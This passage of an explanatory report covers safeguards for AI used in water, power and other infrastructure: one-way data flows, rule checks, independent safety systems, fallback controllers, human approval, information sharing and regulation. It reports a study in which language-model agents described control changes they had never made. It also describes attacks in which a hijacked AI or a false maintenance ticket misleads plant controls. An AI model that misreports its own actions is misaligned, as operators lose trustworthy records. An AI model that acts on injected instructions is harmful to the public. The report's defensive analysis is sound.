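The agencies also recommend that the control network push copies of its data to the AI, so the AI never has to log in to fetch them. An attacker who takes over the AI then has no standing connection to the machinery. Operators can enforce this with a *data diode*, a device that lets data through in only one direction. The drawback is that the AI can only advise, and a person has to relay its recommendations to the plant.

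Under the guidance, people remain responsible for safety, partly because an AI that controls equipment directly can make a problem worse before anyone notices. The agencies want operators to decide in advance who is responsible for what, so that staff and suppliers don't argue about it during an emergency.

Some OT devices now come with AI built in, so a utility may be running AI that it never chose. Contracts should therefore require vendors to disclose AI features, say where the models run, and list their components in a bill of materials. Vendors should also report any sign that the AI can give unsafe advice, and let the operator switch it off. A small town's water utility may have trouble getting a large manufacturer to agree to all these terms.

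Operators should test an AI system first on separate equipment, then in realistic set-ups with real hardware, and finally in the working plant, so that early mistakes harm nobody. The agencies note that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, so an operator can't rely on a certificate instead of testing.

Every process that uses AI needs a way to switch back to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set the thresholds for switching in advance so that staff don't have to judge during a crisis whether the AI is performing badly enough to turn off. The guidance leaves the choice of thresholds to each plant's engineers.

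### An AI that asks for too much chlorine

Suppose an AI at a water plant sets how much chlorine a pump adds. One gram per cubic metre is the same as one milligram per litre, so:

*dose (mg per litre) = chlorine added (grams per hour) ÷ water treated (cubic metres per hour)*

The numbers in this example are invented. At full flow, the plant treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour and the pump normally adds 2,000 grams an hour, which gives a dose of 2 mg per litre. The AI may choose any dose from 1 to 3 mg per litre, and the dose must never exceed 4 mg per litre.

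Suppose an attacker hijacks the AI and makes it request 10,000 grams an hour, which gives 10 mg per litre at full flow. Most layers of protection would stop a request that large. A request for 3,000 grams an hour is harder to judge, because it gives an acceptable 3 mg per litre at full flow but 6 mg per litre at half flow.

| Layer | 10,000 grams at full flow | 3,000 grams at half flow | 3,000 grams at half flow, while a falsified meter shows full flow |
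|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that reads only the request | Stops it if the filter includes the limit | Misses it | Misses it |
| Operator's approval | Should stop it, unless the operator is rushed | May miss it | Probably misses it |
| Rule check using live readings | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it |
| Separate safety system with its own chlorine sensor | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

The filter fails at half flow because it does not receive the flow rate. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested this problem with 15 commands to industrial machines, each safe in one machine state and unsafe in another. Without the state, none of four small language models could reliably tell the two cases apart, even when given the safety rules. With the state, they judged between 0 and 13 of the 15 pairs correctly. An ordinary program that applied the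 rules got all 15 right, but the researchers had used those same rules to define the right answers. Stronger models would probably do better with the readings, but they would still need to be given the flow rate.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tried a rule check on a working air-drying plant in South Korea. Language-model agents had to reach a target humidity or temperature, and they could change one setting in each run. Before passing on a command, fixed software checked that the setting was on the allowed list, that the value was within range, and that no person had recently made a change. The software also limited the size of each step and the total change, which in a real plant would give staff time to notice a drift.

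The software refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands. Fifteen were for settings the agents weren't allowed to change, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one would have changed a setting too much at once. Nobody was attacking the agents. They hadn't been told which setting they could change and had to learn it from the refusals. They still reached the target in 12 of 14 runs, so the limits didn't prevent most of their work.

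In at least four runs, the agents reported changes they had not made. One agent described five changes during more than three hours in which it issued no commands. Operators should therefore rely on the log kept by the checking software, not on the AI's account of its own actions.

The separate safety system in the table works even when the flow meter gives a false reading, because it measures the chlorine itself. If chlorine rises above 4 mg per liter, the system stops the chlorine pump and closes the valve to the town. Stopping the pump alone would send untreated water to customers. For the same reason, the plant also needs a lower chlorine limit. The AI can't override this system because it has no connection to it.

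An attacker may still reach the safety system by another route. *PLCBench* (2026) cites the Triton malware among past attacks that compromised industrial control or protection equipment. The safety system also needs a different design from the AI's, to avoid a common-mode failure, in which the same fault disables both. According to *GURU* (2026), the main common-mode concern with digital controls in nuclear plants is software faults shared by identical copies.

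### A simple controller in reserve

Shutting down the plant is a last resort, so engineers often add a milder step called the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* traces to work published by Sha in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully trust, a simple, trusted controller, and a monitor that selects which controller is active.

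At the water plant, the simple controller would add 2 grams of chlorine per cubic metre of water. Engineers can check that rule for every possible flow, but they can't do the same for the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is often infeasible. The simple controller still depends on the flow meter. If the meter showed full flow when the actual flow was half that, the controller would add 4 grams per cubic metre instead of 2, bringing the dose to the limit.

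In principle, operators can replace the AI without redoing the plant's safety analysis, because the analysis covers the monitor and the simple controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that one widely used method of certifying these systems violates the conditions that make this possible.

The monitor has to act before the water reaches the limit, because a change of controller takes time to have an effect:

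*handover level = safety limit − fastest rise per minute × minutes until the change takes effect*

If chlorine in the outlet tank can rise by 0.1 mg per litre each minute and the simple controller needs ten minutes to stop the rise, the monitor must switch control from the AI to that controller at 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 3 mg per litre to stay within the limit of 4. If a person first has to confirm the alarm, which takes another 20 minutes, the threshold falls to 1 mg per litre. That is below the normal dose, so the AI could never run. The handover therefore has to be automatic, with people investigating afterwards.

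Thapa and colleagues point out that staff can use up those minutes validating an alert, interpreting it, passing it on, getting a decision, acting and confirming that the action worked. In *RISK* (2026), Abbas, Wang and Xu examined attacks that use up a plant's safety margin before an alarm sounds. Of the attacks that two advanced detectors caught, 72% for one and 80% for the other were caught too late for the normal recovery procedure to succeed. The tool that generated the attacks searched for this weakness, so the shares are probably lower for ordinary attacks. But engineers at a working fertilizer plant confirmed that the tool had found a real case there.

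### Approval by people in a hurry

The best recent figures on human approval come from the use of AI agents for programming and other computer work, not from control rooms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

According to Hyrax, people in a test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic used this comparison to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier, but a classifier is also a model that attackers can try to fool.

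Other research supports the general finding. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found in an experiment that people approved 40% to 67% of the actions they were asked about that went beyond an agent's task, depending on the set-up. The rate was highest among people who had written rules for the agent beforehand, perhaps partly because the rules had already blocked some of the easier cases. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping checks when short of time.

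The difference matters to an attacker. The invented attack on 4,000 driverless vehicles lost money once human checks stopped nine in ten attempts. If the checks stopped only 13.6%, the attacker would make a profit of about 191,000 dollars:

*0.2 × 0.864 × 4,000 × 1,000 − 500,000 = 191,200*

Control-room staff may do much better than programmers, but they are also prone to automation bias. A crisis could also overwhelm them with requests, as happened to Waymo's remote assistants.

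Human approval is more likely to work if operators require it only for actions that nobody can undo. At the water plant, staff can reverse a change from 2 to 2.2 mg within minutes, but they can't recall water that has reached the town, so the approval step belongs at the outlet valve. The screen should show the chlorine level from the separate sensor alongside the AI's request and its reasons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that failed human review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

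### How long can people run a plant by hand?

Several water utilities have had to find out. All of these attacks hit conventional equipment.

| Place and date | What the attack disrupted | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas City, Kansas, September 2024 | Not disclosed | Staff switched to manual control as a precaution, with no loss of service | Not reported |
| Minot, North Dakota, March 2026 | The plant's control system | Staff ran the plant by hand | About 16 hours |
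| Braham, Minnesota, July 2026 | Controls for the well and treatment plant | The town used stored water until staff took manual control of a pump | A couple of hours |
| Plymouth, Minnesota, July 2026 | Communications with water equipment | Crews kept the system running | Restored within about two days |

South St. Paul and Maple Plain, Minnesota, kept their water running with manual procedures, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Their systems were among more than 30 in the state that attackers targeted over two days, Stengle and Tucker report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (2026). A ransomware incident also forced a water plant in Minot, North Dakota, into manual operations, according to DysruptionHub's *Minot water plant ransomware incident forces manual operations in North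 Dakota* (2026). Arkansas City announced no disruption, SecurityWeek reported.

In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the water tower gave staff time to find the fault and get the pump working (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Stored water could do the same for staff at the invented plant after its safety system closes the valve.

The same wave of attacks had a worse result near Atlanta, where a pump station failed overnight and officials briefly told people to boil their water. According to the security company LevelBlue, the FBI has warned that a loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater into the pipes. A fallback that takes an hour to start may therefore be too slow, even if it works well afterwards.

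Recovery can also take much longer. A cyberattack in 2026 took a small British power generator offline for four days, according to TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline*. The government said the wider energy system was never at risk. Experts quoted in the article asked why recovery took so long, but the article does not explain the delay.

Governments now want operators to prepare for far longer periods. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a target of running critical services for three months with vital systems cut off from all other networks. CISA speaks of weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. None of the incidents in the table tested operators for nearly that long. A plant that disconnected would immediately lose access to any AI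 running in a supplier's cloud, so a plant that depends on such an AI to operate couldn't isolate itself without shutting down.

A later guide from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends regular tests in which operators isolate all vital systems together, because testing them one at a time may not reveal what each depends on. It also advises keeping a printed copy of the plan. But isolated systems miss security updates, and staff who carry data in on memory sticks may also bring in malware.

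Manual skills fade without practice, and manual control is slower even for skilled staff. Online systems let operators adjust flows and reservoir levels quickly when demand changes, as OPB's *Oregon drinking water system accessed in recent cyber attacks* (2026) explains. A plant could run by hand one day a month to keep its staff in practice, which would give up the AI's savings on about 3% of days. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or what they can see and hear.

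### What the limits cost

Operators often install AI for efficiency, and most of these protections reduce it. Yokogawa's AI cut steam use on one column by 40%, and operators who see such savings will want to let the AI do more. Anthropic reports that business customers who replaced manual approval with automatic checks produced about 25% more code changes, though part of the difference may be because more enthusiastic users switched sooner.

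A reserve controller restricts the AI to conditions from which the reserve can recover. At the water plant, the AI has to keep the dose below 3 mg, although the safety limit is 4 mg. If the best dose is nearly always around 2 mg, this restriction will rarely prevent the AI from using it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) are trying to widen the range of permitted conditions by choosing among several reserve controllers as conditions change.

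A badly placed safety limit can block normal operation. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, had a language model set the targets for a simulated distillation column. A safety check simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead and blocked it if it would break any of nine limits. In one set of conditions, this cut the worst total control error from about 11.5 to 0.77. But 534 of the check's 590 interventions happened because the column's required purity was exactly at a safety limit. Engineers can avoid this by leaving a gap between the normal target and the limit.

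The simulation also suggests which tasks benefit from AI. The language model's total error was at most about 36% of a conventional controller's when the column had to reach new targets under unusual conditions, but about ten times the controller's when the column only had to hold steady against disturbances. These results come from one simulated column and mainly one model. If they hold elsewhere, operators could leave steady operation to conventional control without losing accuracy.

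Where a limit does reduce savings, the operator can compare the two costs. Suppose the dosing AI saves 200,000 dollars a year and the protections reduce that by 40,000. If a serious overdose would cost the utility 10 million dollars, the protections pay for themselves when they lower its yearly chance by more than:

*40,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.4 percentage points*

The utility will struggle to estimate such a small change in risk because there are hardly any recorded attacks of this kind. Its 10-million-dollar figure may also leave out much of the harm to the people who drink the water, in which case the protections are worth more to the town than to the utility that pays for them.

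## What can governments and companies achieve by working together?

Governments and companies can warn each other of attacks, look for flaws in software they all use, and give each operator more reason to protect itself. Their coalitions have so far produced guidance and long lists of flaws, but there is little public evidence that they have prevented attacks on AI. The European Union has gone further and imposed legal duties backed by fines, though its main security rules for AI in infrastructure don't apply until December 2027.

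Each organisation usually has only part of the evidence about an attack. Suppose a water utility finds that its maintenance agent has acted on a false ticket. The utility knows what the agent did. Its supplier can find out which account sent the ticket, the model's developer can test why the model acted on it, and a government agency may recognise the group that stole the account's password. Private companies own much of the infrastructure in countries such as the United States, so officials depend on them for information. Other utilities that use the same supplier need these findings most, because they may be the next targets.

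### When protection pays only if others buy it

One company's weak security can also make another's security spending poor value. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) showed this with airlines in *Interdependent Security*. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in an unscreened bag transferred from another airline.

The same reasoning applies to two companies whose AI agents exchange data. Suppose that an unprotected company has a 10% chance of a direct attack (*p* = 0.1), which would cost it 100 (*L*). If its partner is unprotected, it also has a 50% chance of being attacked through the partner (*q* = 0.5), whatever its own defences. Protection costs 7 (*c*) and stops only direct attacks. A company can suffer the loss only once, so if neither protects itself, each can expect to lose:

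*pL + (1 − p)qL = 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55*

The table gives one company's expected cost in each case.

| | Partner is protected | Partner is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Company buys protection | 7 | 57 |
| Company doesn't | 10 | 55 |

Beside a protected partner, the company saves 3 by protecting itself. Beside an unprotected one, it loses 2, because half of the direct attacks it stops would have made no difference: the loss would have reached it through the partner anyway. Protection is worth buying in the two cases if:

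*partner protected: c < pL = 10*

*partner unprotected: c < pL(1 − q) = 5*

If protection costs 7, the companies can therefore settle into either of two stable outcomes. Either both pay for protection, or neither does and each expects to lose 55. Paying is in each company's own interest if it is confident that the other will pay, so a credible promise is enough to reach the better outcome. If protection cost 12, each company would prefer to stay unprotected even if the other were protected, although both would be far better off paying 12 than losing 55. They would then need a contract or a law, because a promise would not be enough.

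The example depends heavily on the 50% risk from a partner, which is five times the direct risk. If an attack had to hit the partner first (a 10% chance) and then spread half the time, the risk from the partner would be only 5%. Protection would then be worth buying at any price below 9.5, whatever the partner did, so the trap would disappear at a price of 7. The argument for coalitions is therefore strongest where attackers use one company mainly as a way into others, as they did with the security scanner Trivy.

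In a computer network, one unprotected member can endanger all the rest. With *k* unprotected partners, each a separate way in, protection is worth:

*pL(1 − q)ᵏ*

Suppose 20 companies are connected and each unprotected partner adds a 5% risk. If nobody else is protected, protection is worth only 10 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 3.8 to a company, so nobody pays 7 for it. If 13 companies commit to buying it, each of the other seven has only six unprotected partners. Protection is then worth 10 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 7.4 to them, so they buy it too. Twelve companies would fall just short. A later and more general paper, Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security*, calls the smallest group that can tip the rest a "minimum critical coalition". A coalition can therefore succeed without every company if it is large enough and its members keep their promises.

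A government can get the same result with a fine. In the two-company example, any fine above 2 makes protection cheaper for each company whatever the other does, and a subsidy of the same size would also work. Kunreuther and Heal doubted that ordinary insurance would work, because an insurer pays for its customer's loss whoever caused it. They also expected little help from liability law, because it is hard to prove whose negligence allowed the harm. An industry association could do more if its members refused to deal with outsiders who lacked protection. Utilities could similarly refuse to deal with AI suppliers that lack protection.

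Attackers choose their targets, but the model treats attacks as random. Kunreuther and Heal note that a visible burglar alarm sends thieves to the neighbours, which gives the neighbours a stronger reason to buy alarms of their own. Criminals looking for easy money may likewise move on to less protected companies. A state-backed group that wants to attack one particular power company is more likely to break in through that company's least secure partner.

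### Warnings and the time they take

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) collect reports of attacks from companies in one sector and warn other companies in that sector. The United States has had them since the late 1990s, in sectors including finance, electricity and water.

In May 2023, SektorCERT, a centre that monitors the networks of Danish infrastructure companies, saw attackers targeting the same make of firewall at many energy companies. It helped its members respond, and the attack didn't interrupt energy supplies, but the attackers still got into 22 companies. SektorCERT had already urged its members to update those firewalls, but some had assumed that their supplier would do it, and others didn't know they owned the devices.

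The value of a warning depends on speed. Suppose an attacker sends the false maintenance ticket to 100 utilities, five an hour:

*utilities reached = tickets per hour × (hours to notice + hours to warn and block)*

If one utility notices the attack after four hours and the others block the supplier's account two hours later, the ticket reaches 30 utilities. If lawyers spend six more hours approving the warning, the ticket reaches 60. If an attacker sends all 100 tickets at once, a warning would come too late to prevent the attack but would still help the other utilities undo the damage. The name of the stolen account would help them more than the wording of the ticket, which an attacker can easily rewrite.

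In 2024, Crichton and colleagues found well-established channels for sharing news of cyberattacks but no equivalent for AI. Operators at their workshop were unsure what counts as an AI incident or when to report one. The false ticket shows the difficulty. Nobody broke into the utility's network and the agent used only permissions it had, so a manager could easily record the episode as a scheduling mistake.

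American officials have tried to fill the gap. In January 2025, CISA published a voluntary playbook that lists what a company should report about an attack on an AI system, such as the model involved and how the attacker reached it. About 150 people from government and industry took part in the two exercises used to develop it. There appear to be no public figures on how many reports companies have made since. In July 2025, the White House proposed an information-sharing centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to serve all infrastructure sectors. The centre would meet the need that the workshop identified, provided operators can recognise AI incidents.

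Companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Coalition for Secure AI in July 2024. It concentrates on shared methods, and its members write free guides on subjects such as signing models, securing agents and responding to AI incidents. A small utility could copy a good procedure from these guides instead of paying a consultant to write one. But the coalition can't make anyone use the guides, and the number of guides published doesn't show how many systems became safer.

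### An American law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies in the United States legal safeguards when they share threat data with each other or the federal government, as Matishak explains in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026). Without the act, companies may still share, but they face more risk of being sued over what they disclose, so their lawyers have reason to slow the sharing down.

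The act has lapsed at least twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Its latest extension ends on December 11, 2026. On December 8, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend it again and fund the government until March 19.

Few people seem to oppose information sharing itself. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal of the law. Banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to last until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Business groups have tried to attach a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand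 Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

CISA, which receives and distributes many of these warnings, has also lost staff. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, have left since the start of the Trump administration, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). In September 2026 the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people, Geller reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). They would replace about a quarter of those who left, but might not have the same experience or industry contacts. In October the agency began a yearlong review of its services, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical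 infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Nobody has published a good measure of how the cuts affected security. The lawmakers who asked for an investigation in August wrote that little was known about the effects. In June, Senator Mark Warner asked whether the cuts had weakened support for state and local governments (DiMolfetta, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*, 2026). Those governments run many of the water systems that attackers have recently targeted. They also lost free help when their sharing centre began charging for membership after its federal funding ended in September 2025.

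### Project Glasswing and the queue for repairs

There are more figures for judging Project Glasswing than for most coalitions. It began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June.

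Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, which anyone may use and which small teams of maintainers, often volunteers, look after. Anthropic publishes running totals for that part of the work:

| Stage reached by November 2, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by a model | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
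| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a much lower figure of 217, which is VulnCheck's count of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 629 also includes flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to Anthropic. The larger figure is therefore the better measure of repairs.

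Neither number includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, so Glasswing may have done much more good than the public totals suggest, but outsiders can't check this. Some reports were also only weeks old, because Anthropic opened a new scanning service to open-source projects on October 8.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that Glasswing is creating work faster than people can do it. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 entries marked fixed. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so the 15 may be too low, but the gap is too wide for this delay alone to explain.

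Checking vulnerability reports takes skilled people, both at the company that sends them and at the project that receives them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic describes its human capacity to confirm findings as the bottleneck. It now sends some reports unchecked to projects that agree to this. These make up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports and may include false alarms.

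The burden then falls on maintainers. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. This is consistent with Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy rate, which covers only the findings that outside firms checked, about one in six.

VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen runs a smaller service like Anthropic's, so both critics have an interest in the matter. Cornelißen's service has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen attributes this to checking every report carefully before sending it. That approach is slow and has not been tested on tens of thousands of findings.

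Maintainers are also getting less time to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Attackers can use AI to find the same flaws, which is a good reason to hurry. The ledger already lists about 1,650 findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find the flaws while reports wait. But if a fix arrives on day 25, a power plant that plans its outages weeks ahead may be unable to install it before the details become public on day 30.

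In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another of its programmes and widened access to the models. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* quotes experts who also considered repairing flaws the main bottleneck. A coalition that paid engineers to write and test fixes would probably do more for infrastructure now than one that found another 10,000 flaws.

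Glasswing mostly addresses attacks on ordinary software, which also helps protect AI because AI runs on that software. But it doesn't stop an agent from following instructions in a false ticket, because there is no faulty code to fix.

### What the signers of the Paris Call promised

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, 2026, concerns the most capable AI models. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the totals at six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions.

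The signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a common format. Developers promised to disclose known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and maintain ways to shut down models under their control. Shutting down a hosted model could stop an attack, but it would cut off every utility that relied on it, so operators would need a fallback ready.

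The wording on warnings is much weaker. The signers support rapid alerts and recognise the value of better incident reporting, but instead of setting up a new body, they agreed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

In terms of Kunreuther and Heal's model, a promise changes a partner's decision only if the partner can tell whether the company kept it. That is easier to check with a published evaluation in a standard format than with a pledge to test where appropriate. The absence of Google and Meta is a gap because an operator that uses their models gains little from other companies' promises. An absent company may still cooperate elsewhere, as Google did when it helped found the Coalition for Secure AI.

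No power company, water utility, carmaker or freight company signed the declaration. It could improve the models that these companies buy, but it does not give them any duties or a formal role.

### Duties backed by fines

European Union law already requires some of what these coalitions encourage:

| Law | Who has duties | Main security duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, water and health | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours | Countries had to pass national laws by October 17, 2024 |
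| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Report flaws under attack within 24 hours, build products securely and supply security updates | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Mainly developers of AI used as a safety component in infrastructure | Protect against threats such as data poisoning and adversarial examples | December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2, 2026 |
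| AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | Assess serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | Since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

Under NIS2, the most important operators face maximum fines of at least 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the two-company example, a fine above 2 was enough if regulators caught every violation. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20 to have the same effect. Governments therefore need both large penalties and inspectors who understand AI. Many EU countries also missed the deadline for putting NIS2 into national law.

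Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act depends on what it is for. The high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that controls chlorine to keep water safe could well qualify. A maintenance agent that reads tickets and issues work orders may not, even though an attacker could use it to take a pump out of service. An operator covered by NIS2 would still have to manage that risk.

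The Cyber Resilience Act may help with the backlog of software repairs. It largely exempts volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose, but a company that sells a product containing that code must deal with its flaws. Manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years, and should do so for longer if customers can be expected to keep the product longer, as industrial plants do. Over time, this should move some of the work from unpaid maintainers to the companies that earn money from their code.

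The United States has been slower to impose reporting duties. A 2022 law calls for infrastructure operators to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but Geller found that the agency was still finishing the necessary rule in September 2026. Officials would learn of more incidents through mandatory reports than voluntary ones, because victims who fear embarrassment couldn't stay silent. But officials still wouldn't learn of attacks that victims mistook for errors.

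Mandatory reporting also has drawbacks. Filling in forms during the first 24 hours of an attack takes engineers away from restoring the service, and a company that fears a fine may disclose as little as the law allows. Voluntary information-sharing centres can move faster and handle early suspicions that nobody would put in a formal report. The two approaches work best together if a company can send the same report to the regulator and the centre, and if regulators don't use voluntary warnings as evidence for fines.

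### Who writes the guidance and who can use it

AI companies pay for or lead much of the cooperation that is meant to reduce the risks of their products. Microsoft helped fund the workshop report by Crichton and colleagues, and disclosed the funding. Anthropic decides who gets its strongest bug-finding models and also counts the results. Companies that sit on standards groups may also favour measures they have already adopted or can sell.

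Excluding the companies would remove most of the people who know how the models behave. A better safeguard is to publish enough data for outsiders to challenge a coalition's claims, as VulnCheck could with Glasswing because Anthropic had released its ledger. The coalitions that publish only guidance give critics much less evidence to examine.

Protection may not be worth its cost to a small operator. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, companies with different costs may make different choices. If protection costs a large power company 4, it will pay whatever its partners do. If the same protection costs a small-town water utility 12, for a direct risk worth only 10, it won't pay even when everyone else has, and attackers can still reach the others through it. NIS2 generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 employees and no more than 10 million euros in turnover, which spares them paperwork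 but doesn't fix this weakness.

Workshop participants recommended pooling people as well as information. Utilities could lend each other staff during an attack, and a larger company could vet AI products for several smaller ones. If such help lowered the small utility's cost from 12 to 7, protection would become worthwhile once its partners were protected. Another emailed warning wouldn't have that effect on a utility with nobody free to install the fix.
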